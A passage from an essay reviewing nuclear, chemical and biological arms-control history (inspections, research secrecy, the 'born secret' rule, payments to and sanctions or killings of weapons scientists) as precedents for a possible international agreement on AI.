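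START I, which limited long-range weapons, added short-notice inspections and the sharing of telemetry, the data a missile radios back during a test flight. Telemetry shows how a missile performs, and the Soviet Union had often encrypted it. The parties agreed not to encrypt most of this data and to exchange recordings. This is one of the more useful precedents for AI, because two rivals gave each other technical information about weapons still in development. New START, which took effect in 2011, had a narrower telemetry exchange and no permanent inspectors at missile plants.

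These arrangements detected cheating well. Baker found no known major failure under the INF and START systems, which caught the few serious violations attempted. In the best-known case, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile in breach of the INF Treaty. American intelligence had detected the missile years after the resident inspectors left. Russia denied the violation and talks failed. The two parties were equals with no higher authority over them, so the United States could do little except leave the treaty, which it did in 2019.

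New START ended in much the same way. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both promised to keep to the numerical limits, but neither could inspect the other. The treaty expired in February 2026, according to ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*, leaving no binding limits on the two largest arsenals.

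An AI agreement would need the United States and China to inspect each other, and they have much less practice at this than Washington and Moscow. ECFR notes that China has barely any agreements with the United States even on reducing nuclear risks. China has long argued that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed only to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. American and Soviet negotiators relied on satellites alone for fifteen years before they accepted inspectors on the ground.

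The end of superpower limits also strains the NPT, because disarmament was the nuclear powers' side of the bargain. The parties hold a review conference about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed in 2026, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The treaty remains in force without such a document, but the failures make it harder to ask other states for stricter inspections.

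### Did the regime slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Supporters of the NPT and the IAEA say the two deserve much of the credit. Inspections make it difficult to divert declared material, so a government that wants a bomb has to build a second, secret set of facilities, which is slower and more expensive. The treaty also assures countries that their neighbours are not arming, which removes one of the main reasons to arm themselves.

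Sceptics reply that most countries that joined had little wish for a bomb anyway. Many had an American or Soviet guarantee of protection, and a weapons programme would have cost a great deal for little extra safety. South Korea and Taiwan are good evidence for this view. Both pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s while depending on the United States for their defence. American officials used that dependence to make South Korea stop. They stepped in again in 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist told them that work in Taiwan was continuing. IAEA inspections played a part in Taiwan, but the decisive threat was the loss of American support.

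The country cases favour the sceptics on enforcement. The states that gave up or lost their programmes did so because of war, sanctions, dependence on an ally or a change in their own politics, and never because of an inspection report alone. But the sceptics probably give the inspectors too little credit. The United States could more easily press a suspected ally when that ally had signed a treaty and there was physical evidence that it had broken it. The 2015 deal with Iran would have been worth little without inspectors to check that Iran was complying.

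Security guarantees may therefore explain why many states never wanted the bomb, while inspections slowed cheating by those that did and made it easier to detect. Neither works well without a stronger state willing to act on what inspectors find. The United States could threaten to leave Taiwan undefended, but no country has similar leverage over the United States or China.

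## Secrecy in nuclear research

Before anyone had separated enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb, a few physicists tried to limit the spread of knowledge about how to make one. The attempt began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that scientists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, recounts that leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the form he then had in mind.

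The discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938 made the question of secrecy urgent. In a chain reaction, each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. If every fission causes two more, about eighty doublings will split a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second. The sensitive result was therefore the number of neutrons released per fission.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!" By mid-March 1939 their groups had measured about two neutrons per fission. German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands that week. Fermi still regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by a majority vote, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers.

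Szilard's friends then cabled Paris, where Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team was doing the same experiments. They proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, so that the submission date would protect their credit, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Prominent British physicists agreed to help, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted the plan would work.

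Joliot refused to withhold his team's results, and Weart found that he had several reasons besides a belief in open science. His team had already published that fission releases some neutrons. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and if a rival published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought that privately circulated copies would reach Germany anyway. An American news release mistakenly claimed that a Washington laboratory had already announced their discovery, which made the plan look even more hopeless.

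On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. It prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments. Weart concludes that Szilard's push for secrecy very nearly succeeded. This may overstate how close he came, since the possibility of a fission bomb was common knowledge in 1939, according to the historical study *Nuclear Fission* (1986). Still, one good measurement led officials to fund research, which newspaper speculation had not done.

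### The American review committee

Szilard kept pressing for secrecy, withholding his own paper on reactor design and persuading Fermi's student Herbert Anderson to hold back his finished doctoral thesis. Because young physicists needed publications to establish their reputations, Szilard suggested that the government pay them some compensation for not publishing. In April 1940 an admiral told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they liked, but the government would do nothing.

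That spring Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a form of prepublication review, in which papers go to an authority before they appear. The physicist Henry Smyth describes the procedure in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the American government released in August 1945. When a journal editor was unsure about a paper on uranium, he sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a small committee and told the editor the outcome. The scheme had no legal force, but Smyth called it very successful. Breit offered authors eventual publication with the original submission date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit.

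The committee was formed too late to stop one important paper. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported that uranium struck by neutrons turns into a new element, neptunium. This was the main step towards plutonium, but they hadn't connected their work with fission. British scientists protested against the publication, which helped Breit win support.

Physicists did withhold other results, including Fermi and Anderson's finding that pure carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and carbon is cheap. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, so they gave up on it and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the finding might have changed the course of the war. That may overstate the effect, because a German physicist pointed out that impurities could explain the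 bad measurement, and the army judged sufficiently pure graphite too expensive. But a published American measurement would have made the expense easier to justify.

### The missing papers

Specialists could also notice the censorship itself. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals and found that papers on fission had stopped appearing. He inferred that the Americans, British and Germans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

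Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) claims that Stalin promptly acted on Flerov's letter, but this is probably too simple. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, but by then his spies had been reporting on foreign bomb work for about a year. Flerov was still right to infer from the missing fission papers that such work was under way. Censors could have prevented that inference only by letting harmless fission papers through or by planting false ones.

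### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In the spring of 1946, the editor of the *Physical Review* prepared to publish 18 papers that their authors had withheld during the war, including two on the discovery of plutonium. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published After World War II* (2024) reproduces his correspondence. Richard Tolman, who had led the review of which wartime secrets to release, advised him that a withheld paper belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone. Tolman still thought it prudent to ask, because the general espionage law might apply.

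Congress reversed that position in August. The Atomic Energy Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the fissionable material for them, and using that material to generate power. It applied regardless of who had produced the data or paid for the work. Under ordinary secrecy rules, a document is open until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from its creation until an official releases it. MIRI's draft cites this "born secret" rule.

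The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission the power to release Restricted Data. The Department of Energy now holds that power, but since 1954 the Defense Department has also had to agree to the release of data that mainly concern the military use of nuclear weapons. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help a foreign country originally faced up to ten years in prison. The maximum rose to twenty years if the person intended either result, and to life imprisonment or death if the person intended to harm the United States and a jury recommended it. Congress later removed the death penalty.

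A physicist working at home with a pencil could therefore create a secret that she had no right to share. She might not know that it was secret, since the detailed guides to what is secret are often secret too. In 1950 the Commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue with an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, although Bethe had drawn on published information.

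Prosecutors have rarely used the Atomic Energy Act, and mainly against people with official access to nuclear secrets. In 2022, a Navy engineer and his wife received sentences of about nineteen and twenty-two years for trying to sell data on submarine reactors. No court appears to have convicted anyone for publishing nuclear data they had worked out themselves.

### The 1954 revision and security clearances

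Under the 1946 rules, engineers could not design a commercial reactor because the relevant data were secret and only the government could own the plant. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence, and told the Commission to keep reviewing what it could safely release. Companies could get permits to see some of the data that remained secret if their staff had clearances. The government published a great deal of reactor science over the next few years, but the 1954 Act kept the broad definition of Restricted Data.

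A clearance is official permission to see secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required an investigation of a person's character, associations and loyalty before the Atomic Energy Commission could grant one. Officials could also withdraw a clearance, which let them end a scientist's work without proving a crime.

In December 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and later helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In 1949 he had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953 a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets before the Commission suspended his clearance.

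A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The officials who cleared Oppenheimer during the war had known that he had many Communist friends and relatives. He admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The Commission's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyer could not see, and the FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. The day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the Commission upheld the result by four votes to one, citing his character and associations instead. Henry Smyth, by then a commissioner, dissented.

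In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's decision to revoke his clearance because the process had been unfair and had broken the Commission's own rules. His case shows how easily officials can use a rule about access to punish unwelcome advice. Withdrawing a clearance is a strong sanction in a field where all the important work is done in government laboratories, but it has no effect on someone who never had a clearance.

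### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1978 Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot, set out to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy mainly kept the public out of debates about weapons policy. He read encyclopaedia articles and government publications, toured weapons plants with official permission, and interviewed scientists and officials. From these he worked out the basic arrangement by which a fission bomb sets off a much larger fusion explosion. *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish the result.

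The Department of Energy obtained a draft in early 1979, declared that parts of it were Restricted Data, and offered to rewrite them. When the editors refused, the government asked a federal court for an injunction, which the Atomic Energy Act expressly allows. Courts are extremely reluctant to forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

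Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction on 26 March 1979. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers because those documents were historical and because this time the government was relying on a specific statute. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing a magazine would seriously harm free speech, but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

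During the appeal, a researcher working for the defence found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, which officials had declassified by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, described much of the same design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day because an injunction against one magazine could no longer protect the secret, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

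"Born secret" remains law, but the case ended before the appeal court ruled, so no higher court has decided whether the Constitution lets the government ban the publication of nuclear ideas that a private citizen has put together from public sources. The lawsuit also helped to confirm Morland's work, because asking a judge to suppress the article implied that he had got something important right.

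### How much time secrecy bought

The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, came 49 months after the first American one, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Several spies had worked inside the American project, and the most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explains that Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and warned of a problem with plutonium that Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no samples. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design.

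Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet nuclear project are fairly close. In 1950 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Gordon Dean, put it at one to two years, according to the news report *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), written by staff of the institute that led the Soviet project, puts it at about a year. This agreement makes the estimates more credible, because Dean had reason to blame a spy while the institute has reason to credit its own physicists.

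These figures give a rough upper limit on how long secrecy could have delayed the Soviet bomb. With perfect secrecy, the bomb might have come in 1950 or 1951. According to a CIA history, American intelligence made a similar forecast in October 1946, expecting a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Because secrecy did not hold, it delayed the bomb by less than this limit.

Uranium seems to have mattered at least as much as stolen information. Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would get enough uranium. Soviet scientists had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany that spring, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought this alone saved a year in building the first reactor. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them finding or mining uranium. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. Trouble producing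 plutonium, which stolen drawings could not fix, was among the causes of delay.

Secrecy did even less to stop later hydrogen bombs. The 1946 Act ended most wartime sharing with Britain, which nevertheless tested a fission bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The voluntary censorship of 1940 may well have been more useful than the later legal restrictions, because it came when the basic facts were still unknown and a rival was about to make the wrong choice.

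### The cost to lawful physics

The harm that secrecy did to research is hard to measure, because nobody can count the experiments that physicists would have done if they had read the withheld papers. In 1946 Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, wrote that further delay in printing the wartime papers would do "actual harm" by holding up research. The clearest later example of such harm is controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power by joining light nuclei. American, British and Soviet scientists worked on it separately in secret through much of the 1950s. When governments opened the field, largely in 1958, the scientists found that they had duplicated many of one another's ideas and run into the same difficulties.

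Secrecy was worse for Soviet physicists. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences wrote to Stalin to suggest criteria for separating secret physics from open physics, according to *S.I. Vavilov's manuscript letter to Stalin* (2000). Bukharin and Karpyuk, in *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period*, describe how secrecy spread into every branch of science and provoked hidden opposition among scientists.

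Secrecy also misled the people who imposed it. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote Ralph Lapp, a physicist on the American project, complaining that his country's obsession with atomic secrets hid the fact that the Soviet Union had good scientists of its own. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that in 1948, the year before the Soviets tested their first bomb, the Nobel laureate Arthur Compton told a reporter he wouldn't be surprised if they had none before 1970.

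### Were nuclear secrets unusually easy to keep?

Some people argue that nuclear secrecy worked because of the technology itself. They say that rivals had few ways to work around a missing fact, censors could recognise dangerous facts, and a bomb required plants too large to hide.

The evidence is mixed on how much access to secret information helps a bomb program. Lacking it slowed competent physicists but did not stop them. Fuchs's information was valuable because it spared the Soviets months of difficult experiments. But two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kg of uranium-235, before any spy had supplied a figure. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years.

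Recognising a secret was also harder than it looks in hindsight. McMillan and Abelson missed the military significance of their own result. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, wondered whether to publish a mathematical paper on critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. He published it, and Zeldovich and Khariton relied on it for their calculation. By 1946 American officials knew how a finished bomb worked and could list the figures that mattered, yet their successors still put a weapons report on a public shelf. Censors of a technology that nobody has built yet would have to rely, as in 1940, on a few experts to guess where each result might lead.

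The argument from large facilities is the strongest, but it supports controlling materials rather than secrecy. According to CERN Courier, scientists at the Chicago branch of the bomb project, including Szilard, warned policymakers before the war ended that the ideas could not stay secret and that many countries could build bombs if they had fissionable material. A government that learned the design still had to find uranium, then either enrich it or build reactors and extract plutonium. This work took years and left traces that other governments could detect.

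## Measures aimed at weapons scientists

A government that can't keep a weapon design secret can still try to control the people who understand it. The United States did this with Germany's scientists at the end of the Second World War. The Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and physicists, followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how far the German bomb project had got, and seized its uranium, papers and leading physicists. The British then held ten of those physicists in a country house for six months and secretly recorded their conversations. Operation Paperclip brought about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists to work in the United States, including the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. One aim was to keep them from the Soviet Union, and officials altered or overlooked the Nazi records of some recruits. This aim was only partly achieved, because in October 1946 the Soviet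 Union moved over 2,000 German specialists east, mostly against their will.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons scientists lost much of their pay, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In February 1992, the American Secretary of State, James Baker, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced an International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) to pay the scientists for civilian research, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the agreement that November. Russia's parliament would not ratify it, so officials set the center up on a temporary basis. It ran that way for 18 years, according to its first director, Glenn Schweitzer (2012). The Moscow center began funding projects in 1994, and a sister center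 in Kyiv followed a year later.

In *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described how the grants worked. A team at a weapons institute proposed peaceful research, and its government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. American officials then checked that the project fit US foreign policy, asked scientists to judge its merit, and looked for military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half the team. Of the 148 proposals they reviewed for one meeting in 2001, 92 met the criteria, but money was short and only 31 got funding.

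The centers paid scientists directly, into their personal bank accounts. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, while the average Russian worker earned about $4 a day. In a hundred days of grant work, a senior scientist earned roughly twice the average worker's annual pay.

Center staff visited each project at least once, interviewed scientists in confidence and compared their timesheets with the accounts. They had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. The worst violation the Kyiv center reported to GAO was a scientist charging for time he spent in hospital. But staff had no right to ask what scientists did outside the project. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or fewer, and the agreements did not stop them from spending the rest of the year on research for their institutes, including Russian nuclear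 weapons research. The centers could therefore verify the work they paid for, but could not check whether a scientist was also working on weapons.

By the end of 2000, the two centers had employed about 9,700 senior weapons scientists with American money and about 21,000 with money from all donors. Center officials estimated that the Soviet Union had left behind between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists, so American money may have supported anywhere from an eighth to a third of them. Schweitzer later put the number of former weapons scientists in the Moscow center's projects at over 30,000. The center's *Fact Sheet* gives 76,000 "experts", a figure that probably includes many people who never worked on weapons.

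### Did the grants change anyone's mind?

The best evidence comes from a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state. The sample was 602 physicists, biologists and chemists, according to the conference paper *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, and the "rogue" states were North Korea, Iran, Syria and Iraq.

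According to the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture that Ball gave in December 2004, half the sample had received Western grants. Of these scientists, 12 per cent would consider moving to one of the four countries, compared with 25 per cent of those who had never had a Western grant. The exact gap is uncertain, because these two figures average about 18.5 per cent, while the same summary gives 21 per cent for the whole sample. Scientists with a background in weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others.

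Ball concluded that "the programs work", but the survey supports this less firmly than she put it. Donors did not assign grants at random, and scientists with Western contacts may have been both better at winning them and less attracted to a job in North Korea. Ball and Gerber did find that Russian grants made no difference, which counts against the idea that any successful scientist would want to stay, but doesn't rule out an effect of Western contacts. The Russian atomic ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so they could not survey the nuclear weapons designers who worried donors most. The State Department's ISTC programme, whose work they were assessing, paid for the survey.

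Being willing to consider a job is also very different from taking it. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. The grants may be part of the reason, but most of those who left seem to have preferred an ordinary job at home to a weapons job abroad. But the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, pointed out that even one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do the damage.

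### Did the grants keep weapons institutes alive?

Critics complained that the money subsidized the institutes it was supposed to make harmless. American officials knew of this risk and weighed it when they chose projects. The clearest evidence that the risk was real comes from a parallel programme at the US Energy Department, which also paid former Soviet weapons scientists. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of the programme's projects, involving about 6,450 people. More than half of these people had never claimed any weapons experience, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the auditors that the money helped them stay open and recruit and keep younger scientists.

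The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* explains how programmes like these drifted from their original purpose of finding weapons scientists permanent civilian jobs. Such jobs were hard to find in the Russian economy of the 1990s, and Congress wanted results, so managers instead counted the scientists they had "engaged" in research. This encouraged them to fund younger people who had useful skills and fully intended to stay in the weapons complex. The article also rejects the harshest criticism. Some institutes that took Energy Department money had worked on Iran's Bushehr power reactor, and opponents inaccurately described this as American funding for an Iranian bomb.

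The subsidy objection seems much stronger for the 2000s than for the early 1990s. In the early 1990s physicists' salaries had collapsed, and keeping their institutes open was a reasonable way to keep them in Russia. By 2007 Russian officials were saying that their scientists no longer needed the help.

### Why Russia left

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC in August 2010, without giving reasons. Russia's official position was that the center had done its job. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* adds that Russian security agencies worried about espionage and that officials resented the center's tax-free status. American programmes had made the suspicion worse by sending separate teams to ask for access to the same secret sites. Schweitzer thinks Russia withdrew mainly because nobody senior in its government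 wanted to be responsible for the center any longer.

The center moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. In January 2026 the Trump administration withdrew the United States from the sister center in Ukraine, as part of a wider exit from international bodies it called wasteful or contrary to American interests. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026) reports that Russia had spent years accusing that center of funding biological weapons research for the Pentagon. Paying another country's weapons scientists requires its government to let foreigners in, and the trust both centers depended on did not last.

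### Sanctions on Iranian scientists and universities

Governments that wanted to stop Iran's nuclear work had no such cooperation, so they turned to sanctions. From 2006 the UN Security Council froze the foreign assets of named Iranians and organisations, and it later banned some of the individuals from travelling. It also told states to prevent Iranians from receiving specialised teaching in subjects that would help the country enrich uranium or build nuclear missiles. In 2010 it extended the asset freeze to Malek Ashtar, a university run by Iran's defence ministry.

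National and EU measures went further. A 2012 American law denied visas to Iranians who wanted to study for a career in Iran's nuclear or energy sectors. That year the European Union also sanctioned Sharif University of Technology, one of Iran's best universities. An EU court annulled the sanctions in 2014 for lack of evidence, but European governments reimposed them a few months later with a revised justification. In 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned 14 people connected with an Iranian defence research organisation, partly to warn younger scientists against working there.

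It is hard to find a case in which such a listing ended a scientist's career. The Security Council listed Fereydoon Abbasi, one of the few Iranian specialists in separating uranium isotopes, for advising the defence ministry (Zetter, in *Going Nuclear*). In 2011 Iran made him head of its atomic energy organisation. Foreign asset freezes do little harm to a scientist with a secure government job at home. The teaching and visa restrictions probably affected more people, but most of those were students, who might never have worked on a weapon.

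### Killing scientists

The idea of killing weapons scientists dates back at least to the development of the atomic bomb. In December 1944, American intelligence sent the agent Moe Berg to a lecture in Zurich by the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, with instructions to shoot him if Germany seemed close to a bomb. Berg heard nothing alarming and did not shoot. He was right that Germany was not close, since its project was years behind, but he had based his decision on one lecture and a dinner.

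Attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers between January 2010 and January 2012, and wounded Abbasi. A fifth, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, was killed in November 2020. Western governments regarded him as the former head of Iran's secret weapons programme. Many people attributed these killings to Israel, which did not claim them. In June 2025 Israel openly killed a much larger group, including Abbasi, while bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. A sympathetic Washington Free Beacon report, *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'*, puts the number of senior scientists killed at 19.

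#### Delay and replacement

The figure of 19 comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies nuclear programmes and makes the best case that the killings worked. Its *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12 Day War* disputes the common claim that knowledge cannot be destroyed, arguing from history that people can forget, lose or suppress it. It also argues that in a very secret programme only a few people are likely to have understood how the parts fitted together, and that their successors will know less and have more reason to fear for their lives.

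That is plausible for the 2025 attack, which killed many senior people at once and also destroyed equipment and records. It is much less plausible for the earlier killings, since Iran more than doubled its installed centrifuges between early 2010 and late 2013. Political scientists at Georgia Tech have collected nearly 100 cases of "scientist targeting" since 1944. They conclude in Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* that such targeting may delay a programme but is unlikely to end one, and could make a government want the bomb more. Nobody outside Iran can yet tell how long the delay from 2025 will be, partly because inspectors have so little access.

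Experts quoted in WHMI's *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market* (2026) feared that if the Iranian government became unstable, the surviving specialists' knowledge could spread abroad. Western governments faced a similar risk with Russia in the 1990s.

#### Retaliation and cooperation with inspectors

In February 2012, a month after the fourth killing, bombers attacked Israeli diplomatic staff in India and Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement. The response to Fakhrizadeh's death did more damage to non-proliferation. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and an end to the extra inspections Iran had accepted under the 2015 deal, and the government did both in early 2021. Perkovich (2020), in *Why Was Iran’s Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*, argued that the killing was meant to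 cause this kind of trouble, because it would make diplomacy harder for the incoming Biden administration. If so, the killing may have succeeded politically while making Iran's nuclear work harder to monitor.

In 2012 Iranian diplomats told the Security Council, without offering proof, that the assassins had probably used the Council's own sanctions list and information from IAEA interviews with scientists to choose their targets. A government that believes this has good reason to refuse interviews, and its scientists have even more reason. Iran suspected its own staff too. In August 2025 it executed a nuclear scientist, Rouzbeh Vadi, for allegedly giving Israel information about a colleague who died in the June strikes.

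#### The legal and moral dispute

Outside an armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. Killing a researcher whose work might contribute to a bomb years later doesn't meet that test on any ordinary reading. In an armed conflict, soldiers are lawful targets, but civilians are not unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and the International Committee of the Red Cross generally treats weapons research as too indirect to count. Its 2009 guidance records that some of the experts it consulted doubted whether this should hold in extreme cases, such as that of the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. Fakhrizadeh's position differed from a professor's because he was also an officer in the Revolutionary Guards. Several of the June 2025 strikes hit scientists at home and killed relatives and neighbours,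 which raises a further problem.

In *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and Abbas Milani, a historian of Iran, object to the killings on moral grounds, whoever is responsible. They argue that threats to scientists violate the free exchange of ideas, and that the world needs these experts to help manage nuclear dangers. They add that Iranian scientists already face intimidation and prison from their own government.

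Israel defends killing Iranian nuclear scientists on the grounds that Iran's leaders have repeatedly called for its destruction and that it cannot wait until they have a bomb. Supporters add that killing a few people who knowingly work on such a weapon is better than a large war, or a nuclear one. This argument is strong if the targets are building a bomb and nothing milder would stop them. But the evidence for both conditions is secret intelligence that outsiders can't check, and in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a bomb. Israel also carried out the June killings as part of a war, so they were not an alternative to one.

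### Finding the specialists

Paying weapons scientists and punishing them both require knowing who they are. The Soviet case involved tens of thousands of people, and the donors never had a reliable list. They relied on the scientists' own governments to certify them, and GAO found that the State Department could not check this independently. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry never put anyone forward. Apart from some that dealt with biologists, the American programmes did not share their lists with one another. Iran's enemies were looking for dozens of people at most, and found them through intelligence work that no inspectorate could copy openly. The employment monitoring in Scher and colleagues' AI draft would need a more complete register than the donors had, compiled with much less intrusion than the intelligence work against Iran involved.

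Such a register also goes out of date. Schweitzer expected the ISTC to last ten years, and by the time Russia announced its withdrawal, most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died. Meanwhile, others were learning the same skills. A scientist who stays at home on a grant and never speaks to a foreign agent can still train successors, including for other countries. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that expertise was increasingly leaving the former Soviet Union through foreign students rather than emigrants, and described a course for Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg that the Russian government closed in 1998 on security grounds.

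## The chemical and biological weapons treaties

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban the weapons but mostly don't regulate the individual scientists who would know how to make them. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a web page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Nearly every country now belongs to both.

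The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) contain similarly worded bans, but only the CWC has inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has about 500 staff. The BWC has a small support office, which had three full-time staff when Wasil and colleagues described it in 2024. Comparing the treaties is one of the few ways to see what inspectors add, but the comparison is imperfect because germs and chemicals also differ in how useful they are to an army and how easily a government can hide them.

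### What Article I forbids

In Article I of the BWC, governments promise never "to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, or equipment for using them as weapons. Article I of the CWC uses almost the same verbs, "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain". According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, that article also forbids governments to transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations to use them, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to break the rules. MIRI's draft uses similar wording for Banned Research.

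Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention ban the development and production of weapons but don't mention research, though people sometimes cite the treaties as precedents for banning it. The Chemical Weapons Convention even lists research among the purposes for which a country may have toxic chemicals.

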